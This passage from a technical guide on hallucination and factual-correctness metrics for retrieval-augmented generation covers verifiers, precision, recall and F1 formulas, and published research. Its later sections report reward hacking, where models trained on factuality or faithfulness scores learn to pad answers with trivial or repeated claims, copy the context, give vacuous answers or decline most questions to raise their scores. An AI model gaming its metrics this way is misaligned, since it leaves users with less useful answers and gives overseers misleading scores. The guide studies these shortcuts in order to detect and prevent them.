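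FactReasoner was tested on 1,000 true claims, each paired with one supporting passage and one containing misinformation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the language model, FactReasoner accepted 88% of the claims, while the prompts from FActScore and VeriScore accepted 35% and 6%, respectively. With the smaller Granite 8B, a competing prompt did slightly better, accepting 63% to FactReasoner's 61%.

Every claim in this test was true, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The method also can't determine which of two conflicting passages is right. If one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it with equal strength, the probability is exactly 0.5, and a small difference in the language model's confidence decides the verdict. For a metric that measures only whether the evidence supports a claim, it may be better to leave such claims undecided, and a team could list them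 separately for a person to review.

A test on human-labelled biographies is more convincing because it included false claims. With Llama, FactReasoner's F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the FActScore prompt. The improvement came from checking each claim against all the passages retrieved for the biography. When each claim was checked only against the passages retrieved for it, F1 was 0.71. Modelling the contradictions between passages did not improve the score further, since most pairs of passages agreed.

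Checking all the pairs takes many calls to the language model. A biography with 31 claims and three different passages for each has 93 passages, and therefore 2,883 claim-passage pairs. An ordinary prompt takes 31 calls. Comparing the passages with each other adds thousands more calls. The probability calculation takes less than 0.05 seconds.

### Numbers, wording and tables

Some claims are hard even when the right sentence is in front of the verifier. When Yu and colleagues revised the RAGTruth labels, they sorted the 3,540 newly marked errors by type, which gives some idea of what earlier annotators overlooked:

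| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation beyond the source | 38.6% | The source calls a country the easiest place to enter from, and the answer calls it a common route. |
| Wrong number or logic | 25.4% | The source reports 100 sick people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the answer says 100 passengers and 5 crew. |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | The source discusses whether a group could sue, and the answer presents the outcome as settled. |
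| Interference from training | 8.1% | The source names Joe Doe, and the answer writes John Doe. |
| Other | 10.3% | |

All of the answer's words about the sick passengers are in the source, so a verifier can find the mistake only by adding up the numbers. None of the verifiers described here has a separate step for arithmetic. A program could extract the figures and do the calculation in ordinary code, but it would still have to decide what the text implies. For example, subtracting the years in "closed from 2018 to 2021" gives three, but without the months, the closure could have lasted anything from just over two years to almost four. A strict verifier should therefore label the claim "It was closed for three years" neutral, while a lenient one would accept it.

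A good verifier should accept a claim that rewords the context without changing its meaning and reject one that makes the statement stronger. Yu and colleagues found that RT4CHART sometimes treats a cautious statement and a firm one about the same thing as equivalent. It also rejects some faithful claims when the context is repetitive or has small inconsistencies in wording. To reduce these errors, a team could add examples to the prompt, such as one that pairs the context "may close in 2027" with the claim "will close in 2027" and gives a verdict of 0.

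Yang and Huang use a simpler remedy for very short answers. They insert a bare date or name into the sentence "The answer to [the question] is: [the answer]" and give that sentence to the classifier. The factual correctness metric in Ragas doesn't take the question as input, so a team would have to build the sentence before computing the score.

Tables are difficult for methods that divide or group the evidence. On RAGTruth texts written from structured data, the Deepchecks system's F1 was 72.2%, compared with 90.1% on question answering. Yang and Huang's system had an F1 of 41.0% on the structured-data texts and 85.8% on question answering. A number in a table means little without its row and column headings, and splitting the table can separate the number from them. Rewriting each row as a sentence, such as "Saturday tours cost 5 euros", before checking would keep them together.

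### Requiring two verifiers to agree

Since classifiers and prompted models make different mistakes, a team can run both and accept a claim only if both label it supported. Suppose each verifier wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones, and their errors are independent. Together they would accept 1% of the unsupported claims but reject 19% of the supported ones. In practice the errors overlap, because some claims are hard for any verifier, so the pair would accept more than 1% of the unsupported claims and reject fewer than 19% of the supported ones.

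Afzal and colleagues use this rule in FActBench, with DeBERTa as the classifier and GPT-4o mini as the prompted model. They check each claim against the source document first, and check the claims that fail against Wikipedia. Eight people with a medical background rated 80 texts for factual correctness on a scale from 1 to 100, with two people rating each text. The average scores were:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | DeBERTa | Both must agree | Human rating |
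|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Answers from supplied passages | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Answers from memory | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that the joint verdict agrees best with the experts when the model has a source text, though the classifier alone agrees almost as well. In the third row, GPT-4o mini accepted every claim, so its vote did not change the results. The figures are averages over 20 texts per task, and two methods can have the same average while disagreeing about most of the individual texts.

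Some of the benchmark's other figures can't come from the stated rule. Under that rule, a claim that fails either check fails the joint one, so the joint score can't exceed the lower of the two separate scores. But for GPT-4o mini's summaries, checked against the source document only, the benchmark lists 95.8 for the prompted model, 77.4 for the classifier and 86.6 for the joint verdict, which is the average of the other two scores.

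## Computing precision, recall and F1, and how the score can be inflated

Once the verifier has judged every claim, the rest is counting. Ragas uses three counts:

- True positives (TP) are claims in the response that the reference supports.
- False positives (FP) are claims in the response that the reference doesn't support.
- False negatives (FN) are claims in the reference that the response doesn't support.

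The scores follow from them:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 is their harmonic mean, as before.

In the library example, the reference supports the claims about the closure dates and free entry but not those about the repairs and the 8-euro tours, so TP and FP are both 2. The response omits the reference's claim that tours cost 5 euros, so FN is 1. Precision is 2/4 or 0.50, recall is 2/3 or 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. Faithfulness is higher, at 3/4 or 0.75, because the context also supports the claim about repairs.

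Substituting the counts into the F1 formula gives a shorter version:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

This version makes it easier to see how each mistake affects the score. The wrong price counts twice, because 8 euros is a false positive and the missing 5 euros is a false negative. The repairs count once. Leaving out the price would raise F1 to 0.67. Keeping the wrong price but leaving out the repairs would also raise it to 0.67, so removing a true detail improves the score as much as removing an error.

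### Choosing between precision, recall and F1

F1 can be the same for an incomplete response and one that contains a hallucination. In an example from the Ragas documentation, the response is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and the reference also gives the tower's height as 1,000 feet. Precision is 1.0 and F1 is 0.67. If the reference gave only the location and the response added an invented height, precision would be 0.5 and recall would be 1.0, but F1 would still be 0.67.

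Precision is therefore the mode for detecting hallucination against the reference, and recall is the mode for finding omissions. F1 is useful for ranking systems. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *RAGCHECKER*, a set of metrics developed mainly at Amazon. They expect users choosing a system to want one number, and developers to need separate numbers that show where the errors come from.

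Ragas also has a setting called beta, which changes the balance between precision and recall. The documentation says that values above 1 favour recall and values below 1 favour precision, but it doesn't print the formula. The standard one, as given in PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.fbeta*, part of a machine-learning library, is:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

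With the default beta of 1, the score is ordinary F1. For the library response, a beta of 2 gives 0.625 and a beta of 0.5 gives 0.53. The change is small because precision and recall are fairly close. For the incomplete answer about the Eiffel Tower, the same two values of beta give 0.56 and 0.83.

Precision over a test set can be averaged across answers or calculated from all the claims pooled together. Suppose one answer has a single claim, which is supported, and another has 20 claims, of which 10 are supported. The average of the two precisions is 0.75, while pooling the claims gives 11/21, or 0.52. Averaging weights every answer equally, whereas pooling gives more weight to answers with more claims, so a team should report which method it used.

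### Recall that depends on how the response is split

The recall formula has a flaw. Its true positives are claims in the response, while its false negatives are claims in the reference, so their sum is not the number of claims in either text.

Suppose the splitter divides "It was closed from 2018 to 2021" in the response into "It closed in 2018" and "It stayed closed until 2021", but leaves the reference as it was. TP rises to 3, which raises precision to 0.60, recall to 0.75 and F1 to 0.67, although the answer says nothing new. The opposite can also happen. If the splitter keeps the response's first sentence whole, the reference doesn't support it, because it includes the repairs. The table compares all three splits, and the last column shows recall counted only over the claims in the reference:

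| How the first sentence of the response is split | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Ragas recall | F1 | Recall over reference claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Two claims: dates, reason | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Three claims: start, end, reason | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The response covers two of the reference's three claims no matter how the splitter divides it, so only the last column measures coverage. The top row matters most in practice because Ragas defaults to low atomicity, which tends to keep sentences whole.

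In an extreme case, recall is undefined. Suppose the response is the single unsplit claim "It was closed from 2018 to 2021 for repairs", and the reference is the single claim "It was closed from 2018 to 2021". The reference doesn't support the response's claim, so TP is 0. The response does support the reference's claim, so FN is also 0. Recall is therefore 0/0, even though the response covers everything in the reference.

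Ru and colleagues avoid the problem by defining recall as the share of the reference's claims that the response entails. They define precision and F1 as Ragas does. A sample output in *RAGChecker*, a guide from the makers of the LlamaIndex library for RAG applications, shows how much the definition can affect recall. Its precision is 66.7%, its recall 27.3% and its F1 38.7%. These figures fit a reference with 11 claims, of which the response covers three and misses eight. If the response had three claims, two of them correct, the Ragas formula would give a recall of 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the splitter had produced six claims from the same response, four of them correct, the formula would give 4/(4 + 8), or 33%. Ru and colleagues' definition would give 27.3% in both cases.

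A team that uses Ragas can make the same correction without more language model calls if its program keeps the individual verdicts, because counting false negatives already requires a verdict on every reference claim. Precision still depends on the splitting, as the table shows, so scores are comparable only if the same splitter produced them with the same settings.

### Answers that the formulas handle badly

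If a response contains no claims, precision is 0/0, so the evaluator has to choose a value. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give such responses a precision of zero. FactGRPO, one of the training methods they tested, avoids dividing by zero by adding 1 to the total number of claims. This formula rewards length even when precision is perfect. A response with five claims, all supported, scores 5/6 or 0.83, while one with 20 supported claims scores 20/21 or 0.95.

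Refusals can also be scored in several ways. Suppose the reference gives an answer but the model says "I could not find this in the text." Precision is undefined if the splitter extracts no claims, and zero if it extracts the claim that the text doesn't contain the answer. If refusals are left out of the average, a model can raise its score by declining more often. Amatya and colleagues found this with KnowRL, another training method. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 2.00 to 5.71, but the trained model declined most of the questions and the metric excluded refusals. It is safer to count refusals separately and treat them as correct when the context doesn't contain the answer.

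Very short responses give coarse scores. A response with one claim can only have a precision of 0 or 1, so a single mistaken verdict can change it from 1 to 0. Short responses can also get inflated scores, even with F1. In the library example, "Entry is free" leaves out two thirds of the reference, but its F1 is 0.50, not far below the 0.57 for the full response.

#### Claims that matter more than others

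The formulas also give every claim the same weight. In an answer with 20 claims about a medicine, a wrong dose and a wrong approval date each lower precision by 0.05. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 6,733 queries with responses minimally changed to remove or falsify the key information. Existing metrics were not very sensitive to these changes, but metrics that accounted for each claim's relevance and importance to the query detected them more reliably.

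Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply weights to recall. A language model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. A program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance. Then:

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts

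Suppose both ratings are 5 for the closure dates and free entry, and 3 for the price of a tour. With equal weights, their importance is 2, 2 and 1. The library response covers the first two, so its weighted recall is 4/5, or 0.80. If it had missed the dates instead of the price, weighted recall would be 3/5, or 0.60. Unweighted recall is 0.67 in both cases.

Jafari and colleagues found that models covered a few highly important facts better than they covered the full set. The drawback of weighting is that the score then depends on a language model's ratings. A fact rated 1 on both scales has no weight, so leaving it out doesn't lower the score. For a context-based test set with short references, a person could check the ratings or mark the essential facts by hand.

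### Raising the score with obvious or repeated claims

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, so adding claims that are sure to pass raises it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect FActScore by repeating ten times that he is a human.

To test how far the score could be inflated, they trained two models, Mistral 7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2, to write bad biographies. They trained one version of each to write obvious statements and another to repeat easy facts in different words. GPT-2 reached a FActScore of 82.2% by stating the obvious, compared with 54.0% for Mistral 7B's ordinary biographies.

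Their remedy, Core, works between the splitter and the verifier and selects which claims to count. It aims to remove repetition and favour informative claims.

To measure how informative a claim is, Core starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies these include "X is a person" and "X breathes". A model estimates the probability that the claim is true given each of these statements, and the claim's weight is

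w = −log P(claim | statement)

using whichever statement makes the claim most probable. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% probable has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% probable has a weight of 3.0.

Core then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight, subject to two conditions. No chosen claim may entail another, and at least a fixed share of the chosen claims must follow from the text they came from. The second condition guards against claims the splitter invented. Subtracting a small amount from every weight makes the weights of the most obvious claims negative, so Core leaves those claims out.

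The weights also prevent a model from raising its score by listing every possibility. Suppose an answer is split into the claims "The coin lands heads", "The coin lands tails" and "The coin lands heads and tails". One of the first two must be true, so ordinary precision would be at least a third, or 50% if the splitter had listed only those two. But the combined claim is so improbable that its weight exceeds that of the other two together. Core therefore selects only the combined claim, which is false, so precision is 0.

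The results for biographies, with and without Core, were:

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Repetition raised GPT-2's score less, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into good biographies and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals under FActScore, but not with Core.

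Core also lowers some scores for normal answers. On medical questions, scored with a different metric, Mistral 7B's score for normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues tested whether Core penalises bad text but did not compare its scores with human labels, so it is unclear whether the lower figure is more accurate. Core relies on NLI models to find repetition, and their mistakes affect what it selects.

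#### Padding a comparison with a reference

It is harder to inflate factual correctness than FActScore with obvious statements, because the reference has to support each one. "The library is a building" is true, but it isn't in the library reference, so adding it would lower precision. Vague versions of claims in the reference still count as true positives, however. If the response also included "There are tours" and "It was closed for a time", TP would rise from 2 to 4, and F1 from 0.57 to 0.73. Part of this increase comes from the flaw in recall, and F1 would be 0.67 if recall were counted over the reference's claims.

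Core's rule against entailment would undo this. "Tours cost 8 euros" entails "There are tours", so Core would keep only the claim about the price, which has the higher weight. It would likewise keep the claim about the closure dates and drop the vaguer one. This leaves the original four claims and a precision of 0.50.

Metrics that estimate recall without a reference are easier to inflate. A common method, described by Amatya and colleagues, divides the number of supported claims by a fixed target number K and caps the result at 1. Padding the answer with supported claims therefore raises both precision and recall, even if the claims are irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

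### Raising the score by saying less

A response can also get a better score by leaving out claims that might be marked unsupported. In the library example, removing the claims about the repairs and the tour price raises precision to 1.0 and F1 to 0.80. Recall stays at 0.67 because neither claim was in the reference. Using F1 instead of precision therefore doesn't discourage a system from deleting unsupported claims, although it does penalise deleting supported ones.

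Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied deletion as a way to repair answers. They took 916 answers from RAGTruth that a detector had flagged, split them into 7,926 claims, and had a language model check each claim against the source. For the 3,014 claims that failed, they compared three repairs:

- Removal deletes the claim.
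- Extraction replaces it with the closest piece of source text, or deletes it if that doesn't pass a check.
- Rewriting has a model correct the claim, and falls back on extraction if the correction doesn't pass.

One claim said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Removing the claim deleted both details, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

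Three language models then judged whether each whole answer still contained a hallucination against the source:

| Repair | Claims kept | Flagged by Qwen | Flagged by Llama | Flagged by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Removal | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Extraction | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

The more a repair deleted, the better it scored with every judge. Removal kept 64.3% of the text on average and rewriting kept 80.1%.

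Much of the deleted material may have been sound. Among the rejected claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to human labels, people had marked an error in only 40%. The pipeline also changed 83.5% of the 176 answers that annotators had labelled free of hallucination. Some of those changes may have been justified, since later annotators found many errors that the original RAGTruth labels had missed. The judges' verdicts can't settle this, because the judges agreed poorly with one another and, before any repair, flagged 74% to 98% of the answers labelled free of hallucination.

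The amount of text kept doesn't measure quality. In one case, extraction replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its confusing menu, and the study counted the new sentence as retained content. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were useful. Mulakkayala and colleagues conclude that a pipeline can achieve almost any hallucination score by deleting enough of the answer.

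If a team checks the repaired answers with the same verifier that selected the deletions, the faithfulness score is even less informative. Every remaining claim has already passed that verifier, so the score would be 1.0 unless some verdicts changed between runs.

### What happens when a model is trained on the score

Training makes these weaknesses more serious because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

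Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared two rewards for Qwen3-8B, an open model. One was VeriScore, used here as the share of an answer's claims that retrieved web pages support. The other was a binary reward, for which a language model compared the whole answer with the retrieved pages and gave 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

The hallucination rates below are shares of unsupported claims in long answers and shares of wrong answers to short questions, all answered from memory. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model prefers an answer to one from another system:

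| Training reward | Hallucination in long answers | Hallucination in short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on VeriScore reduced hallucination, but the answers became less useful. Chen and colleagues found that the model could get a high VeriScore with correct but irrelevant information or trivially true general statements.

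They chose a binary reward because it gives no partial credit. Under VeriScore, padding an answer that contains an error raises its reward from, say, 0.80 to 0.90. Under the binary reward, the answer gets 0 until the error is gone. They also considered it less sensitive to style and to noise in retrieval and checking. Training ran two to four times faster because the binary reward judges the answer in one step without splitting it into claims.

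On biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly by removing wrong ones, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model learned to say "I don't know" more often, which the reward counts as correct. It declined 55.2% of the questions in one test set, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

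With a binary reward and a weak KL penalty, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, which contain little that could be contradicted. A stronger penalty prevented this. Binary scoring alone does not explain the results. When Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward, giving 1 to answers that scored at least 0.5, the answers still became less useful. They attribute their success to combining binary scoring with judging the response as a whole.

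#### Copying the context

Those models answered from memory. A model that has a context can get a high faithfulness score even more easily, by copying from it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages support. They then measured how much of each answer was copied word for word and how many of its sentences were "vacuous", meaning that the question alone supported them. For a question about a song, "The song was released" is vacuous. Exact match is a separate check of whether the answer contains the expected facts.

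| Training | Faithfulness | Copied text | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

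Faithfulness rose to nearly 99%, but the answers shrank to a fifth of their length and contained far fewer of the expected facts. Each penalty suppressed one shortcut and encouraged another. For example, the model declined almost two thirds of the questions when penalized for copying.

A high score earned by copying doesn't show that the model can restate the text accurately, though a quotation may be just what someone reading a contract wants. Pham and colleagues' own reward credits a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it says more than the question, and the passages support it. The reward also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being next to a good one. Across four models and five datasets, the median result was a 38% lower error rate in the sentences the models wrote themselves, and 46% more such sentences that the passages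 supported.

#### Other ways to design the reward

A fixed cost for each claim removes the incentive to write only the safest one. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses the reward

r = Σ (*z* − ε)

where *z* is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and ε is the cost. If a model thinks a claim has a probability *p* of being correct, including it adds *p* − ε to the expected reward, so the claim is worth making whenever *p* is above ε. Take three possible claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and let ε be 0.5. The expected reward is 0.45 for the first claim alone, 0.75 for the first two and 0.85 for all three. Expected precision moves the other way, from 0.95 to 0.88 to 0.78, so a model trained on precision would stop after one claim.

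This reward still gives credit for correct claims that have nothing to do with the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a term for relevance raised that preference rate to 54.4%, with precision still 23.1 points above the original. When a large reward for detail was also added, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original, and the preference rate fell to 45.7%.

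Amatya and colleagues had less success with a reward of this design. They retrained the same open model with FactGRPO, KnowRL and three other published methods, and none improved significantly on the original overall. The FactGRPO model included supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt in 36% of its biographies. But they ran FactGRPO for only a tenth of the published number of training steps, so this is weak evidence against the full method.

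Rewarding only recall causes the opposite problem, since nothing discourages a model from adding more to its answer. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) trained models on lists of points that an answer should cover and found that the models exploited the reward. Adding a precision term, which required each part of the answer to be necessary and correct, reduced the problem.

The score can be inflated even without training a model. A team that tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the best factual correctness score also selects for whatever raises the score, including brevity and copying. The team can spot these shortcuts by recording the number of claims, answer length, refusal rate and share of copied text for each prompt. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, answer length fell from 74 words to 14, which would have raised suspicion even if nobody had read the answers.

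## Turning scores into a hallucination flag

A hallucination flag is a yes-or-no label on an answer. The simplest way to produce one is to choose a cut-off, such as 0.6, and flag every answer whose factual correctness score is below it. But F1 also falls for reasons unrelated to hallucination. All four answers below score 0.50 on the library question. The third is scored against a reference that contains only "Entry is free.", and the others are scored against the usual reference.

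| Response | Main cause of the low score | Precision | Recall | F1 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry is free. | Omission | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| It was closed from 2018 to 2021 for repairs. Entry is free. It opened in 1932, and there are tours on Saturdays. | True additions | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| It was closed from 2018 to 2021. Entry is free. Tours cost 5 euros. | Thin reference | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
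| It was closed from 2018 to 2021 after a fire. Entry is free. Tours cost 8 euros and last two hours. | Invention | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Only the answer about the fire contains a hallucination. Using precision instead of F1 would avoid flagging the answer that only omits facts, but the answer with true additions has the same precision and recall as the answer with invented ones. Telling those two apart requires checking the additions against the context.

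### Checking each claim against both texts

Each claim in a response can be checked against the context and against the reference, which gives four possible results:

| | Reference supports the claim | Reference does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Context supports it** | Matched: "Entry is free." | Supported addition: "It was closed for repairs." |
| **Context does not support it** | Outside knowledge: "Tours cost 5 euros", if the search had missed the sentence about tours | Unsupported: "Tours cost 8 euros." |

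An unsupported claim is a hallucination against both texts, though it may still be true. For example, "The library lends books" would be unsupported here but is almost certainly correct. Outside knowledge is a hallucination against the context only, which matters if the model was instructed to use only the context. A supported addition is usually harmless, unless the context is wrong and the model has repeated its error. The table excludes omissions because a missing fact is not a claim in the response.

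Precision and faithfulness alone are not enough to fill in the table. The original library response has four claims, a precision of 0.50 and a faithfulness of 0.75. Two of its claims are matched, one is a supported addition and one is unsupported. But a response with one matched claim, two supported additions and one piece of outside knowledge would have the same scores and no unsupported claims. A program therefore has to split the response once, check the same list of claims against both texts, and save both verdicts for each claim.

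### How much of a low score is hallucination

RAGChecker, the set of metrics by Ru and colleagues, makes this division. Its "hallucination" measure is the share of claims that neither the reference nor any retrieved passage supports. "Self-knowledge" is the share that only the reference supports. "Noise sensitivity" is the share that only the retrieved passages support. RAGChecker reports noise sensitivity separately for passages that contain something from the reference and passages that don't.

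Ru and colleagues tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. The table shows GPT-4's results with BM25, which searches by matching words, and E5-Mistral, which searches by comparing embeddings. The matched share is precision minus self-knowledge.

| Type of claim | RAGChecker measure | GPT-4 with BM25 | GPT-4 with E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Precision minus self-knowledge | 57.6% | 60.6% |
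| Supported addition | Noise sensitivity | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| Outside knowledge | Self-knowledge | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Unsupported | Hallucination | 8.7% | 5.7% |

Across the eight systems, the reference did not support 38% to 48% of claims, but only 3% to 10% had no support in either text. Counting every claim unsupported by the reference as a hallucination would have overstated the hallucination rate several times over.

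Ru and colleagues call the supported additions incorrect and conclude that models trust a relevant passage as a whole, including the parts that don't answer the question. Many of the additions may be incorrect, but in six of the ten fields GPT-4 had expanded short answers into the long references, and those references may not include every correct detail. Noise sensitivity includes both misleading material and true details that the reference lacks.

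RAGChecker also helps to explain omissions. E5-Mistral retrieved passages containing 83.5% of the reference's claims on average, and GPT-4 included about 60% of the claims available to it. Better search could therefore recover at most the sixth of the claims that retrieval missed, and most omissions happened when GPT-4 wrote the answer.

### Misreading the context or going beyond it

A model can make an unsupported claim by misreading its context or by adding something from elsewhere. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, separates the two. In this benchmark, a program summarises the surroundings of a point on a map in a "brief" of finished figures, and a model answers questions about the place. Each claim gets one label for its source, the brief or outside knowledge, and one for its correctness. An invented passage about central Paris illustrates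 the four combinations:

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The area has 8,440 residents. | Brief-true | The brief gives this figure. |
| It has over 90 restaurants. | Brief-false | The brief lists 79. |
| It is in the Marais. | Recall | The brief omits the name, but it is correct. |
| It has three metro stations. | Hallucination | The brief has no information on transport. |

A faithfulness check would reject the last three claims without distinguishing between them. Perez's labels show what to fix, since a model that misreads figures needs a different remedy from one that invents metro stations. The labels don't require a reference answer. A person or a language model checks claims from outside the brief against real-world facts, and the brief takes priority if the two conflict.

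Perez ran 16 configurations of open models ten times each on places in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. The last question about each place included a false premise that the brief contradicted, such as easy access to supermarkets in a part of Chicago that had none. There, models that generally rejected the premise had hallucination rates of 0% to 2.1%, and those that accepted it had rates of 9% to 16%.

In the Hanoi case, the false premise was that hardly anyone lived in the area. Almost every model accepted it, yet the hallucination rate stayed near zero because the models used the brief's own figures and called 7,131 residents "low". This counts as misreading under Perez's labels. For six configurations, at least half of the claims in the final answer were false according to the brief. A flag based only on the "hallucination" label would have missed nearly all of these failures, so a flag should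 cover both hallucination and misreading.

Merging the misreading and hallucination labels also makes the labelling more reliable. A human annotator and Claude Fable 5.1 labelled the same 2,203 claims and agreed on 85.0% of the four-way labels. When Perez reduced the four labels to acceptable or wrong, agreement rose to 91.6%. In 44 cases, for example, both rejected a claim that endorsed the false premise, but the annotator labelled it a misreading and the model labelled it a hallucination.

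### Estimating whether an unsupported claim is true

Teams that accept true additions need to know which unsupported claims are false. FRANQ, the method that Fadeeva and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, estimates this without searching the web. It divides the probability that a claim is true into two parts:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

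Suppose a checker gives both "Tours cost 8 euros" and "The library lends books" a 0.1 probability of being faithful to the context, and either would have a 0.95 chance of being true if it were. If the chance of being true when unfaithful is 0.2 for the price and 0.9 for the books, the results are:

- Price: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.275
- Books: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.905

A faithfulness check would treat the two claims identically, while FRANQ would flag only the price.

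For long answers, FRANQ gets P(faithful) from AlignScore, a trained classifier. To estimate whether an unfaithful claim is true, it removes the retrieved passages from the prompt and measures the probability the model still assigns to the claim's words. For a faithful claim, it uses the same measure with the passages left in. FRANQ then uses labelled examples to convert these measurements into probabilities that the claims are true, with separate conversions for faithful and unfaithful claims. For long answers, its performance levelled off at about 300 labelled claims. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities.

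Fadeeva and colleagues labelled claims by Llama 3B, a small open model, and found that 91.0% were true but only 37.3% were faithful to the retrieved passages. Flagging every unfaithful claim would have flagged more than ten times as many claims as were false. The gap is unusually wide because the prompt told the model to draw equally on the passages and its own knowledge.

Finding the few false claims was still difficult. Detection was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. On the Llama 3B claims, random guessing would score about 0.06, AlignScore alone scored 0.075, and the main version of FRANQ scored 0.140. That version was the best method for two of the four models tested. It can help decide which claims a person should check first, but a score of 0.140 is too low for rejecting claims automatically.

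FRANQ was more useful when the retrieved passages were unreliable. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the passages retrieved for short questions. They scored how well each method chose answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AlignScore got −0.03, since an answer that repeats a planted error is still faithful to the passage. FRANQ got 0.48, after the researchers changed it for this test to score faithful answers by the probability the model assigned them without the passages.

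### Both scores in a telecom test

*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues, 2024), a study from Ericsson, was an early test of factual correctness and faithfulness together. It used 715 questions that experts had written about mobile-network standards. The study predates the current factual correctness metric. The version it used had the same F1 formula, but a language model listed the true positives, false positives and false negatives in response to a single prompt, instead of splitting text into claims and judging them in separate steps.

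For each question, the system retrieved one passage, and Mistral 7B wrote an answer from it. With a standard embedding model for the search, the average scores were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Retrieved passage | Questions | Factual correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 502 | 0.77 (0.29) | 0.91 (0.19) |
| Wrong | 213 | 0.24 (0.34) | 0.71 (0.35) |

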